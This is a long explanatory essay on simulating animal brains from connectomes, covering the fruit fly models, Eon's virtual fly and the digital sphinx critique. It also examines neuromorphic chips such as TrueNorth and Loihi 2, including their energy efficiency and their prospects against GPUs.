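In November 2025 American and Japanese researchers presented a simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, the outer layer of its brain, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports that the simulation has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The researchers divided each neuron into many compartments and calculated the electrical signals in every branch. They hope to use the simulation to test ideas about how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages the brain.

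The simulation covers only the cortex, which contains about one-seventh of a mouse's neurons. Its blueprint came from databases of cell types and of connections between regions, not from an individual mouse, because the largest piece of rodent brain that anyone had imaged finely enough to trace was about one cubic millimetre. The animation in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state. The model has no body, so nobody can check whether it would produce a mouse's behaviour. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, called it "only the first step".

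Researchers in China have since simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, using most of the supercomputer LineShine (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *CerebroSim*). They took the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which shows regions of the brain and the bundles of fibres between them but can't show individual synapses. Storing that many synapses would take too much memory, so the program recalculates them by a fixed rule whenever it needs them.

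This is clever engineering, but synapses that a short rule can regenerate can't contain anything a person has learned, so the simulation has little in common with a copied brain. It ran at only about 1% of the computer's full speed, mostly because neurons send tiny messages to scattered destinations, which supercomputers handle badly. A simulation of this size is a good test of a computer and could be useful for studying disease, but it is not much closer to an emulation than a smaller simulation with equally rough wiring.

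### The fruit fly in two equations

Fruit flies walk, fly, fight, court and learn with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and their connectome, unlike a mouse's, has been completely mapped. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of a female's brain with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues built a working model from a slightly earlier version of the map, with 127,400 neurons.

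They treated every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest kinds that still produces spikes. It has a voltage *v*, which rests at –52 millivolts, and an input *g*, which is what remains of the signals it has recently received. With time in milliseconds, these change as follows:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v + 52)}{20}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{5}$$

The neuron "integrates" because *g* pushes the voltage up or down. It is "leaky" because the voltage drifts back to –52 when the input fades. If the voltage reaches –45, the neuron fires a spike, returns to –52 and can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches the next neurons 1.8 milliseconds later. For each synapse from the first neuron, a receiving neuron's *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts if the first neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory.

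For example, suppose a neuron at rest receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses. Its *g* jumps by 27.5, and about nine milliseconds later its voltage peaks at 4.3 millivolts above rest, which is below the 7 it needs to fire. Two such spikes arriving together would make it fire, but if the second came 50 milliseconds after the first, most of the voltage from the first would already have leaked away.

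The connectome supplied the number of synapses, and a machine-learning program predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. Every other value was the same for all 127,400 neurons. The researchers took most of those values from earlier work on flies and adjusted only one, the 0.275, until sugar had about the right effect on MN9, a neuron that lifts part of the proboscis (the tube a fly eats with).

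### What the 91% measures

The researchers switched neurons on or off in the model, noted which others responded, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Many of these experiments used optogenetics, a technique that alters a fly's genes so that light can activate or silence chosen neurons. The model's predictions agreed with the experiments in 91% of the 164 cases the researchers could test.

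Most of those predictions came from one screening experiment, in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly lifted its proboscis.

| | Fly lifted it | Fly didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it wouldn't | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 types, or 95%. But since most neurons have nothing to do with feeding, always answering "it won't" would have been correct 87% of the time. Shiu and colleagues therefore also report the accuracy without this screen, which was 84%. The top row of the table is more impressive, because 10 of the 11 types that the model predicted would make flies lift the proboscis did so, compared with only 13% of all the types.

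The model's response to sugar depended on its wiring. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run with the real connections, but in only 1 run out of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random. The model also predicted that some taste neurons called Ir94e would discourage feeding, though less strongly than the neurons that detect bitterness, even though earlier research had linked Ir94e neurons with attraction to salt. Experiments confirmed this. Activating the Ir94e neurons put flies off weak sugar water but not strong sugar water, while activating the bitter-sensing neurons put them off both.

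The 91% is therefore good evidence that wiring explains much of how a fly starts to eat or clean its antennae, but it doesn't mean the model reproduces 91% of a fly's behaviour or brain activity. Even strong sugar stimulation activated only 455 neurons, fewer than 0.4% of those in the model. Shiu and colleagues did not expect the exact firing rates to be right, and compared only broad differences.

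The model's neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect. This probably explains why the model missed a neuron that seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitor. The model also ignores hunger, hormones and the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond. Errors in whether a connection excites or inhibits did more harm than errors in its strength. Changing the strength of all synapses by 30% lowered accuracy by only a few points. But when the researchers treated glutamate, a common signalling chemical, as excitatory instead of inhibitory, the share of false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

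### Eon's fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco where Philip Shiu now works, gave this brain model a virtual body. Its video shows a virtual fly walking across sand towards slices of banana, stopping to clean itself when imaginary dust collects on it, and then eating. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), the company announced on 7 March the first brain upload with several behaviours, and wrote the next day that it had uploaded a fruit fly. A technical explanation followed on 10 March.

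That explanation, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a loop with four parts:

1. Something in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. A program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain and turns their activity into instructions for the body.
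4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

Eon warned that steps of 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. The body, called NeuroMechFly, came from other researchers, who based it on an X-ray scan of a real fly and gave it 87 joints. The brain model steers it through very few neurons:

| Neurons | Effect on the virtual body |
|---|---|
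| DNa01 and DNa02 | Turning |
| oDN1 | Speed of walking forwards |
| Antennal descending neurons | Cleaning the antennae |
| MN9 | Eating |

All of these except MN9 are descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. A real fly has more than a thousand of them, and its nerve cord turns their signals into movements of its six legs. Eon's fly has no nerve cord, so its legs are moved by controllers that other software trained to imitate walking flies. Eon compares the few neurons it uses to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let you predict where the car will go without simulating its engine.

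The simulated fly also has a model of the visual system, which passes activity to the brain model. Eon calls this activity "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does. The company lists many other limits, including that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The engineers chose by hand how strongly a neuron's activity affects, for example, turning speed. They also cautioned against treating the simulation as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

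The explanation candidly describes something much more modest than an upload. In the roadmap's terms, an emulation has to reproduce the inner causes of behaviour, and here the inner causes of walking are not a fly's. Shiu told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it was fair to say this was "not a full blown copy of a fly". He prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

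Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in walking can hide a brain model's faults. If the brain model sends a badly timed signal, the body's walking controllers still turn it into a tidy step. The virtual world may also be so simple that the fly has only one sensible thing to do at each moment. A short program that made the fly clean itself when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk towards food might have produced much the same video.

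The brain model contributes something, since its circuits for feeding and cleaning had already passed tests on real flies in the 2024 study. The video adds a body and a useful way to connect it to the brain model, but hardly any new evidence that the brain model is accurate.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made this point with an experiment. About two weeks after Eon's announcement they released a virtual animal with the brain of a worm and the body of a fly, which they called a digital sphinx. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, explain how they built it:

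1. They simulated the worm's 302 neurons, using its connectome, and never adjusted the connections between them.
2. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, mixed together at random.
3. They attached an artificial neural network to the worm's motor neurons and let it control the 42 actuators (simulated motors) in the fly's legs.
4. They trained this last network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies.

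The sphinx walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and move by wriggling. A fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The trained network had learned to turn whatever activity the worm's brain produced into steps. Brunton and colleagues concluded that they had learned nothing about either animal from the model.

Lifelike behaviour is strong evidence of a faithful copy of a brain only if unfaithful copies rarely produce it. In Shiu's test, the real wiring made MN9 fire in every run, while shuffled wiring did so in one run out of a hundred. MN9 firing therefore favours the real wiring by about 100 to 1, though the researchers had given the real wiring an advantage by tuning the strength of its synapses. If a worm's brain can make a fly's body walk as well as a fly's brain can, the walking isn't evidence for one brain over the other.

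The sphinx is not an exact reconstruction of Eon's fly, and Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to make one. Eon's brain model sends a few commands to controllers already trained to walk, whereas the sphinx's network was trained to walk while connected to the worm's brain. In both cases, though, training on the movements of real flies produced the realistic steps. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

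Brunton and colleagues also believed that a random network would have done as well as the worm's connectome, but they didn't test this. A reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked them to try a random or shuffled network in place of the worm's brain. Another pointed out that wriggling and walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. It might be much harder to get a worm's brain to steer a fly by sight. These are reasonable objections to calling the sphinx meaningless, but they don't make its walk better evidence of a faithful copy, because the brain was still a worm's.

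The same reviewer asked how anyone could have discovered that the model was wrong if they hadn't known it from the start. The Carboncopies Foundation's answer is to compare activity inside the emulation with activity inside the real brain. A fly's brain contains a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. A faithful emulation should have the same moving patch, and researchers could check for it whether or not the fly reached its food. Such checks are not yet possible for most of the brain because, according to Schons, recordings of single neurons cover only about 1% of a fruit fly's brain.

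### The male fly and *Doom*

On 3 September 2026 Google and its scientific partners released a finished map of a male fruit fly's nervous system. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) gives its size as 166,691 neurons and 124.2 million synapses. The map covers the brain, the parts that process vision, and the nerve cord, all from one animal, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*. A modeller can therefore follow signals from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles, including the part of the path that Eon had to replace with trained controllers.

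Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, made it play the shooting game *Doom*. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's light-sensing neurons, and a program translates the resulting activity into moving, turning and shooting. When the player gets hurt, two dopamine neurons fire and change the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the part of the brain where flies form memories. Playground.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports Wormuth's warning that there was no evidence that the fly learned to survive longer, and that an earlier version had failed a test of simple conditioning. The model still played poorly after thousands of rounds. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes a fly playing *Super Mario 64* that makes Mario take off and bump into a wall repeatedly.

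Other demonstrations looked more skilful. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined those whose code he could find. In the one behind the title, a fly appears to slash at blocks in time to music. Its creator admitted that the model had been trained too long on a single song, couldn't play others and made little use of visual input. Other programmers had attached a flexible network to the connectome and trained that network, as with the sphinx, or had used backpropagation to adjust the connectome itself. Mineault concluded that most of the demonstrations didn't include a full loop from sensing to movement, and that in some the connectome was irrelevant.

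Wormuth's clumsy fly is in some ways a more informative experiment than the fly that simply memorised a song. It is set up to learn through connections that real flies use for learning, so its failure suggests that something important is missing, either from the model or from the way he connected it to the game.

### A walking rhythm from the wiring

The best result of the autumn got much less attention. The sphinx had relied on a trained network to walk, but some of the same researchers wanted to know whether a fly's own wiring could produce walking. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026) simulated the nerve cord and activated descending neurons to see how each affected the neurons that move the legs. DNg100, which biologists already knew could make a fly walk, produced the strongest rhythm.

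The researchers then removed neurons from the simulation until they reached a minimal circuit that could still keep the rhythm going. It had three neurons, two excitatory and one inhibitory. Nobody had known the structure of such a circuit for walking in any animal. The rhythm alone doesn't keep a fly upright or get it over an obstacle, but this time it came from the fly's wiring. Biologists can now test the result by looking for these three neurons in living flies and seeing how silencing them affects the walk.

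## Hardware built like a brain

The worm and fly models all ran on ordinary computers. Some engineers proposed building computers with parts that work like a brain's. If a brain's abilities come from how its parts work, such a machine might be intelligent without anyone writing an intelligent program.

Isaac Asimov's positronic brain is a fictional version of this machine. Asimov wrote his first robot stories in 1939 and 1940, when the positron was a newly discovered particle and the word sounded scientific. He said little about how the brain worked, except that it contained an alloy of platinum and iridium. It gave his robots a form of consciousness, and the Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, were built into it at the factory.

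### Mead's silicon neurons

In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, gave the idea of brain-like hardware a basis in physics, starting with energy. A microprocessor of the time used about 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. Mead estimated that the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving about ten pulses a second, and runs on a few watts. Each of the brain's operations would then use about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, a billion times less.

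Mead attributed the high energy use of digital chips to their design, not to neurons being made of better material. Switching one transistor took only a millionth of the energy of a digital operation. He attributed a factor of 100 to the wires that carried signals around the chip, because charging them took most of the energy. The other factor of 10,000 came from the number of transistors that had to switch to perform one operation.

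He thought engineers could recover much of this by copying two features of the nervous system. The first was to keep data beside the circuits that use them, as a synapse stores its own strength. The second was to use the physics of the components to do arithmetic. At low currents, the current through a transistor rises exponentially with the voltage that controls it, and the current through a nerve cell's ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) behaves in much the same way. A few transistors can therefore imitate a synapse. Addition needs no extra components, since currents that flow into the same wire add up.

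Mead's colleague Misha Mahowald used these principles in a silicon retina. Each point on the chip compared the light falling on it with a weighted average of the light on its neighbours, which made edges stand out. Mead calculated that such chips used about 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, 10,000 times less than digital chips and 100,000 times more than the brain.

Mead wrongly expected digital chips to become only about a hundred times more efficient before reaching physical limits. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives figures for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, that work out at 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, making it more than 500,000 times more efficient than the microprocessor of 1990. Some of the gain comes from much simpler arithmetic, but neuromorphic engineers still had to compete with far more efficient digital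 chips than Mead had expected.

### One spike's journey

Most of the large neuromorphic chips that followed were digital, but they kept the memory close to the circuits and communicated by spikes. They contain many cores, which are small processors with their own memory. Suppose neuron A on one core has a synapse onto neuron B on another:

1. Incoming signals push A's voltage, which is just a number in its core's memory, over a threshold. A fires and its voltage resets.
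2. A's core sends a short message across the chip. The message needs to contain little more than an address, because every spike is the same.
3. B's core looks up the strength of the synapse in its own memory.
4. The core adds that strength to B's voltage. This is one synaptic event.
5. If B's voltage is now over the threshold, B fires too. If not, B sends nothing and its voltage gradually leaks away, as in the fly model.

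Most AI runs on graphics processors (GPUs) such as the H100, a type of chip originally developed for video games. A GPU usually fetches connection strengths from separate memory chips, multiplies each by the sending neuron's activity and adds up the results, even if that neuron was inactive. Suppose 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others, and only 20 fire. The GPU performs a million multiplications, while a spiking chip handles 20,000 synaptic events.

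The comparison changes if most neurons are active, or if many people use the same network at once. In the second case, the GPU can fetch each connection strength once and use it for everybody.

### The energy of a synaptic event

*2D Memory Transistors for Neuromorphic Computing* puts the brain at 10¹⁵ synapses and 20 watts. With Mead's ten pulses a second, each synaptic event costs

$$\frac{20}{10^{15} \times 10} = 2 \times 10^{-15} \ \text{joules}$$

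IBM (2014) reported that its TrueNorth chip performed 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, or 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation. That is about 11,000 times the energy the brain uses per synaptic event. At this rate, matching the brain's number of events would take about 220 kilowatts.

Both figures are uncertain. If synapses receive one pulse a second on average instead of ten, each event in the brain uses ten times as much energy. Katti and colleagues list 400 billion operations per watt for TrueNorth instead of 46 billion, perhaps because a busier chip spreads its fixed power use over more events. With both changes, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 125.

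Mead was right about the energy needed to move signals, and his point also applies to brains. Katti and colleagues report that the grey matter of the cortex uses about 3 watts, more than half of it for communication and only about 0.05 watts for computation.

### The machines and what they were for

In 2008 DARPA, the American military's research agency, started a programme called SyNAPSE to build neuromorphic machines on the scale of a brain. In its announcement, which Modha (2008) reproduced in *SyNAPSE*, DARPA wrote that the real world demands an intelligence that nobody had yet captured in an algorithm, and that it wanted to "break the programmable machine paradigm". Dharmendra Modha led IBM's team, which competed with two others. According to HPCwire's *Brainy IBM Chip Packs One Million Neuron Punch* (2014), the programme had received $53 million by the time IBM unveiled TrueNorth.

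The TrueNorth chip had a million neurons and 256 million synapses on 4,096 cores. It used 63 milliwatts while processing video, according to *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (2014). DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) suggested using it in robots and remote sensors that have little electrical power. DARPA's *Program Summary* describes the goal of SyNAPSE as low-power computers that scale to biological levels and does not mention intelligent machines.

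Other groups had different aims:

| Machine | Neurons | Power | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (IBM) | 1 million | 0.07 watts | Recognising patterns on very little power |
| SpiNNaker (Manchester) | Up to 1 billion | About 100 kilowatts | Simulating brain circuits in real time |
| BrainScaleS-2 (Heidelberg) | 512 per chip | 5.6 watts | Simulating neurons about 1,000 times faster than life |
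| Loihi 2 (Intel) | Up to 1 million per chip | 2.3 watts | Research on efficient AI |
| Hala Point (Intel) | 1.15 billion | Up to 2.6 kilowatts | The same, with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips |

SpiNNaker uses over a thousand times as much power per neuron as TrueNorth because it runs its neurons as software on a million small, ordinary processors. The software lets researchers change the neuron model whenever they like. BrainScaleS, like Mead's retina, instead uses analogue circuits whose voltages behave like a neuron's. The Human Brain Project supported both SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS.

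Supporters have claimed that such machines save energy, make brain emulation affordable, and produce general intelligence by themselves. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be true of a machine even if the others were false.

### Saving energy

Neuromorphic chips save energy on small tasks where little happens most of the time. DARPA reported that TrueNorth used about a hundredth of the energy of conventional systems on pattern-recognition tests. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) describes a vision chip called Speck, which uses 0.42 milliwatts at rest and between 0.7 and 15 milliwatts on typical tasks. It is well suited to a camera that waits for something to move.

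The advantage is much smaller at full load. Based on figures Katti and colleagues collected, Loihi 2 can perform 15 trillion operations per joule, SpiNNaker's successor 6.4 trillion and the H100 5.65 trillion. Loihi 2 is therefore less than three times as efficient as the H100, far below the factor of 10,000 that Mead measured in 1990.

Language models are a harder test, because they have many more connections and use most of them constantly. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million parameters for Loihi 2. Each connection strength is either zero or a fixed amount, positive or negative, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. The model's neurons exchange 16-bit numbers rather than all-or-nothing spikes. The table shows results for generating text one token at a time,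 with a sequence length of 1,000 tokens.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted model on Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.4 |
| Same model on an H100 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2, 500 million parameters, on a small Nvidia Jetson GPU | 14.0 | 0.8 |

The H100 does so badly because it is serving one user, which leaves most of its capacity unused. When it processed a 16,000-token text in parallel, it used a quarter as much energy per token as Loihi 2. The Loihi 2 figures are also estimates, based on running one block of the model on one chip. Qwen2 is a better model too, averaging 51% on six language tests against 40% for the adapted one. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* cites later work in which several Loihi 2 chips used as little as a tenth of the energy used by small GPUs.

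IBM's team later built NorthPole, a chip that keeps memory beside the processors but does not use spikes. *A Scalable NorthPole System* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that uses 30 kilowatts. It runs three copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model, and each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds. The team kept the part of Mead's argument about wires but dropped most of the biology. Modha told *PNAS* in 2025 that they were "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the design.

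Because NorthPole keeps its memory on the chip, large models need many chips. Each chip holds 224 megabytes, so it takes about 360 of them to match the 80 gigabytes attached to one H100. A model with 120 billion parameters needs 440 cards in two racks, although OpenAI designed it to fit on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. The largest models would need thousands of cards.

### Making emulation affordable

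Before IBM had a chip, Modha's team simulated large networks of neurons on supercomputers to help design one. In November 2009 the team announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, reported that the network had 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, ran on 147,456 processors and was 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. Its wiring followed statistics from cat brains rather than the connectome of any individual cat. The team won the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing.

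Henry Markram, whose Blue Brain Project had started as a partnership with IBM, wrote a furious letter about IBM's cat brain simulation to the company's chief technology officer and copied reporters. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes his objection that the neurons were points, with no branches and no detailed ion channels. In the full text, which jbenet (2012) posted online, he wrote that his own team had simulated tens of millions of such points four years earlier as a routine test. He thought IBM's simulation was not even close to an ant's brain.

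Modha had not claimed that the simulation could do what a cat does. He wrote that it "does not chase the rat", and that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) defended the work as computer science, since spreading such a large network evenly over so many processors was difficult. But the term "cat-scale" was bound to mislead people, because it described the network's size by naming an animal that could do far more than the simulation.

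In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued that neither IBM nor Markram had a clear test of success, though Markram's neurons were more realistic. He pointed out that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say they are like a brain. IEEE Spectrum remarked that nobody had managed to simulate even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water. Shiu and colleagues did roughly that in 2024, using less than a ten-thousandth as many neurons as IBM but with a real animal's wiring.

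Neuromorphic chips can run such a model. *Syn2Logic* (2026), which describes a tool for designing these chips, cites work by Wang, Theilman and colleagues, who simulated the fruit fly's connectome on Intel's Loihi 2 chips in 2025. They needed 12 chips, although Intel's headline figures suggest that the fly's 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses should fit on one. Some neurons in real brains have enormous numbers of connections, which are hard to fit into small, separate memories.

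It is less clear that these chips beat conventional ones at simulating brains. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (2025) cites a 2018 study by Knight and Nowotny in which GPUs simulated a patch of cortex faster, and with less energy, than the neuromorphic hardware of the time. *Linking Brain Structure, Activity, and Cognitive Function through Computation* cites later studies in which neuromorphic hardware was faster and used less energy. Which performs better seems to depend on the model being simulated and on which hardware is newer.

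Emulating a human brain would still take a lot of hardware and power. About 75 Hala Points would provide 86 billion neurons, but each machine has only 128 billion synapses, or about 111 per neuron. Providing 10¹⁵ synapses would take about 7,800 machines and 20 megawatts, roughly the power used by a very large supercomputer. These figures assume that simple neurons are enough. If an emulation needed detailed ion channels, engineers might have to design new chips, whereas users of a conventional computer could change the program.

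Cheaper hardware would also do nothing about the shortage of experimental data, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider the main barrier to emulation.

### Why spiking networks are hard to train

A spiking network also needs the right connection strengths to do anything useful, and backpropagation has trouble finding them because a small change to a spiking neuron's inputs may have no effect or a large one. A neuron in the fly model fires if its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. Suppose its inputs raise the voltage by 6.5 millivolts. Strengthening them by 5% increases the rise to 6.8, and the neuron still doesn't fire. Another 5% increases it to 7.2, and the neuron fires. The error therefore stays flat and then jumps, much like the mesas and cliffs on which Friedberg's learning machine failed.

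Researchers usually get round this with an approximation called a surrogate gradient. The network fires normal spikes when it runs, but during the backward pass the training program treats the threshold as a smooth slope, so a neuron at 6.5 millivolts counts as nearly firing. This works well enough to train spiking language models, but the program has to store what every neuron did at every time step, which takes a lot of memory.

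Brains seem to use rules that are more local. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which Markram helped to discover, a synapse typically grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. A chip can apply this rule efficiently because all the information it needs is already at the synapse. But the synapse gets no information about whether the whole network gave the right answer, which brings back Minsky's credit-assignment problem.

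Engineers usually avoid this difficulty by training a network on GPUs or other conventional hardware and then transferring it to the neuromorphic chip, according to Katti and colleagues.

### How graphics processors won

In his history of the field, *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) recalled that the first issue of the journal *Neural Computation*, in 1989, contained papers both on training networks by backpropagation on general-purpose computers and on building special low-power chips. Video games then created a mass market for GPUs, which happened to be good at the arithmetic that neural networks need.

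In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, used two gaming GPUs to train a network in six days to recognise objects in photographs. The network, AlexNet, won a major contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry. Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected to do better simply by waiting for faster GPUs and more data. Anyone could buy the same hardware and try a new design by changing the software, while someone with a new idea for a neuromorphic chip might have to wait months for a factory to make it.

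Mead replied that the two approaches are converging. By 2015 Google was using its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit, which passes data between neighbouring circuits to avoid moving it to and from distant memory. It performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per joule as the ordinary processors and GPUs of its generation. GPUs have since become specialised for neural networks too. Mead still thought an analogue chip might run a trained network on a ten-thousandth of the power of a digital one, but he listed serious obstacles, including noise that builds up from layer to layer and transistors that differ slightly.

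Katti and colleagues blame immature software, difficult training and a shortage of suitable commercial tasks. They argue that new hardware will become necessary because conventional chips are approaching a minimum energy use of about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. But they don't expect neuromorphic chips to join GPUs in data centres soon, and recommend them for robots, sensors and other devices with limited power. This niche is sensible, but much less ambitious than DARPA's goal in 2008.

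### Intelligence from the hardware alone

The way IBM developed its TrueNorth chip is a good argument against the idea that brain-like hardware would be intelligent by itself. HPCwire reports that in 2013, a year before TrueNorth appeared, its designers had software that simulated the chip on ordinary computers. If the right program made TrueNorth intelligent, the simulated chip running that program would behave just as intelligently, only more slowly. An analogue chip is harder to copy exactly, but its circuits are noisy, so a useful program for it can't depend on perfect precision. This argument doesn't settle whether a simulated chip could be conscious, but general intelligence concerns what a machine can do.

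The better argument in DARPA's announcement was that programmable machines needed people to supply algorithms, while brains automatically learned the important features of their surroundings. Four years later AlexNet, which ran on programmable machines, learned to pick out useful features from photographs. People had supplied the learning algorithm but not the features. Language models have since come close to general intelligence in the same way, so nobody had to break the "programmable machine paradigm".

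Some researchers still expect more from the hardware. Garrett Kenyon of Los Alamos National Laboratory says that human brains can change according to how they interpret the world and that current AI can't, and he hopes neuromorphic systems will help. A January 2025 review in *Nature*, by 23 specialists, described similar ambitions. Gert Cauwenberghs, one of its authors, told UTSA that future chips might approach the scale and efficiency of "self-learning capacity in the mammalian brain". Chips that learn while they work, using little energy, would be valuable, and current language models have trouble forming lasting memories. But someone would still have to find a learning rule that works, and they could test it on a GPU first.

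In 1990, Mead thought electronics could do anything the nervous system does "if we understand the principles" by which it processes information. Kenyon imagines a drone as small and as smart as a mosquito. It could not carry a GPU, so it would need the kind of chip Mead proposed. Its designers would also need to know how a mosquito's brain guides it to a person in the dark.
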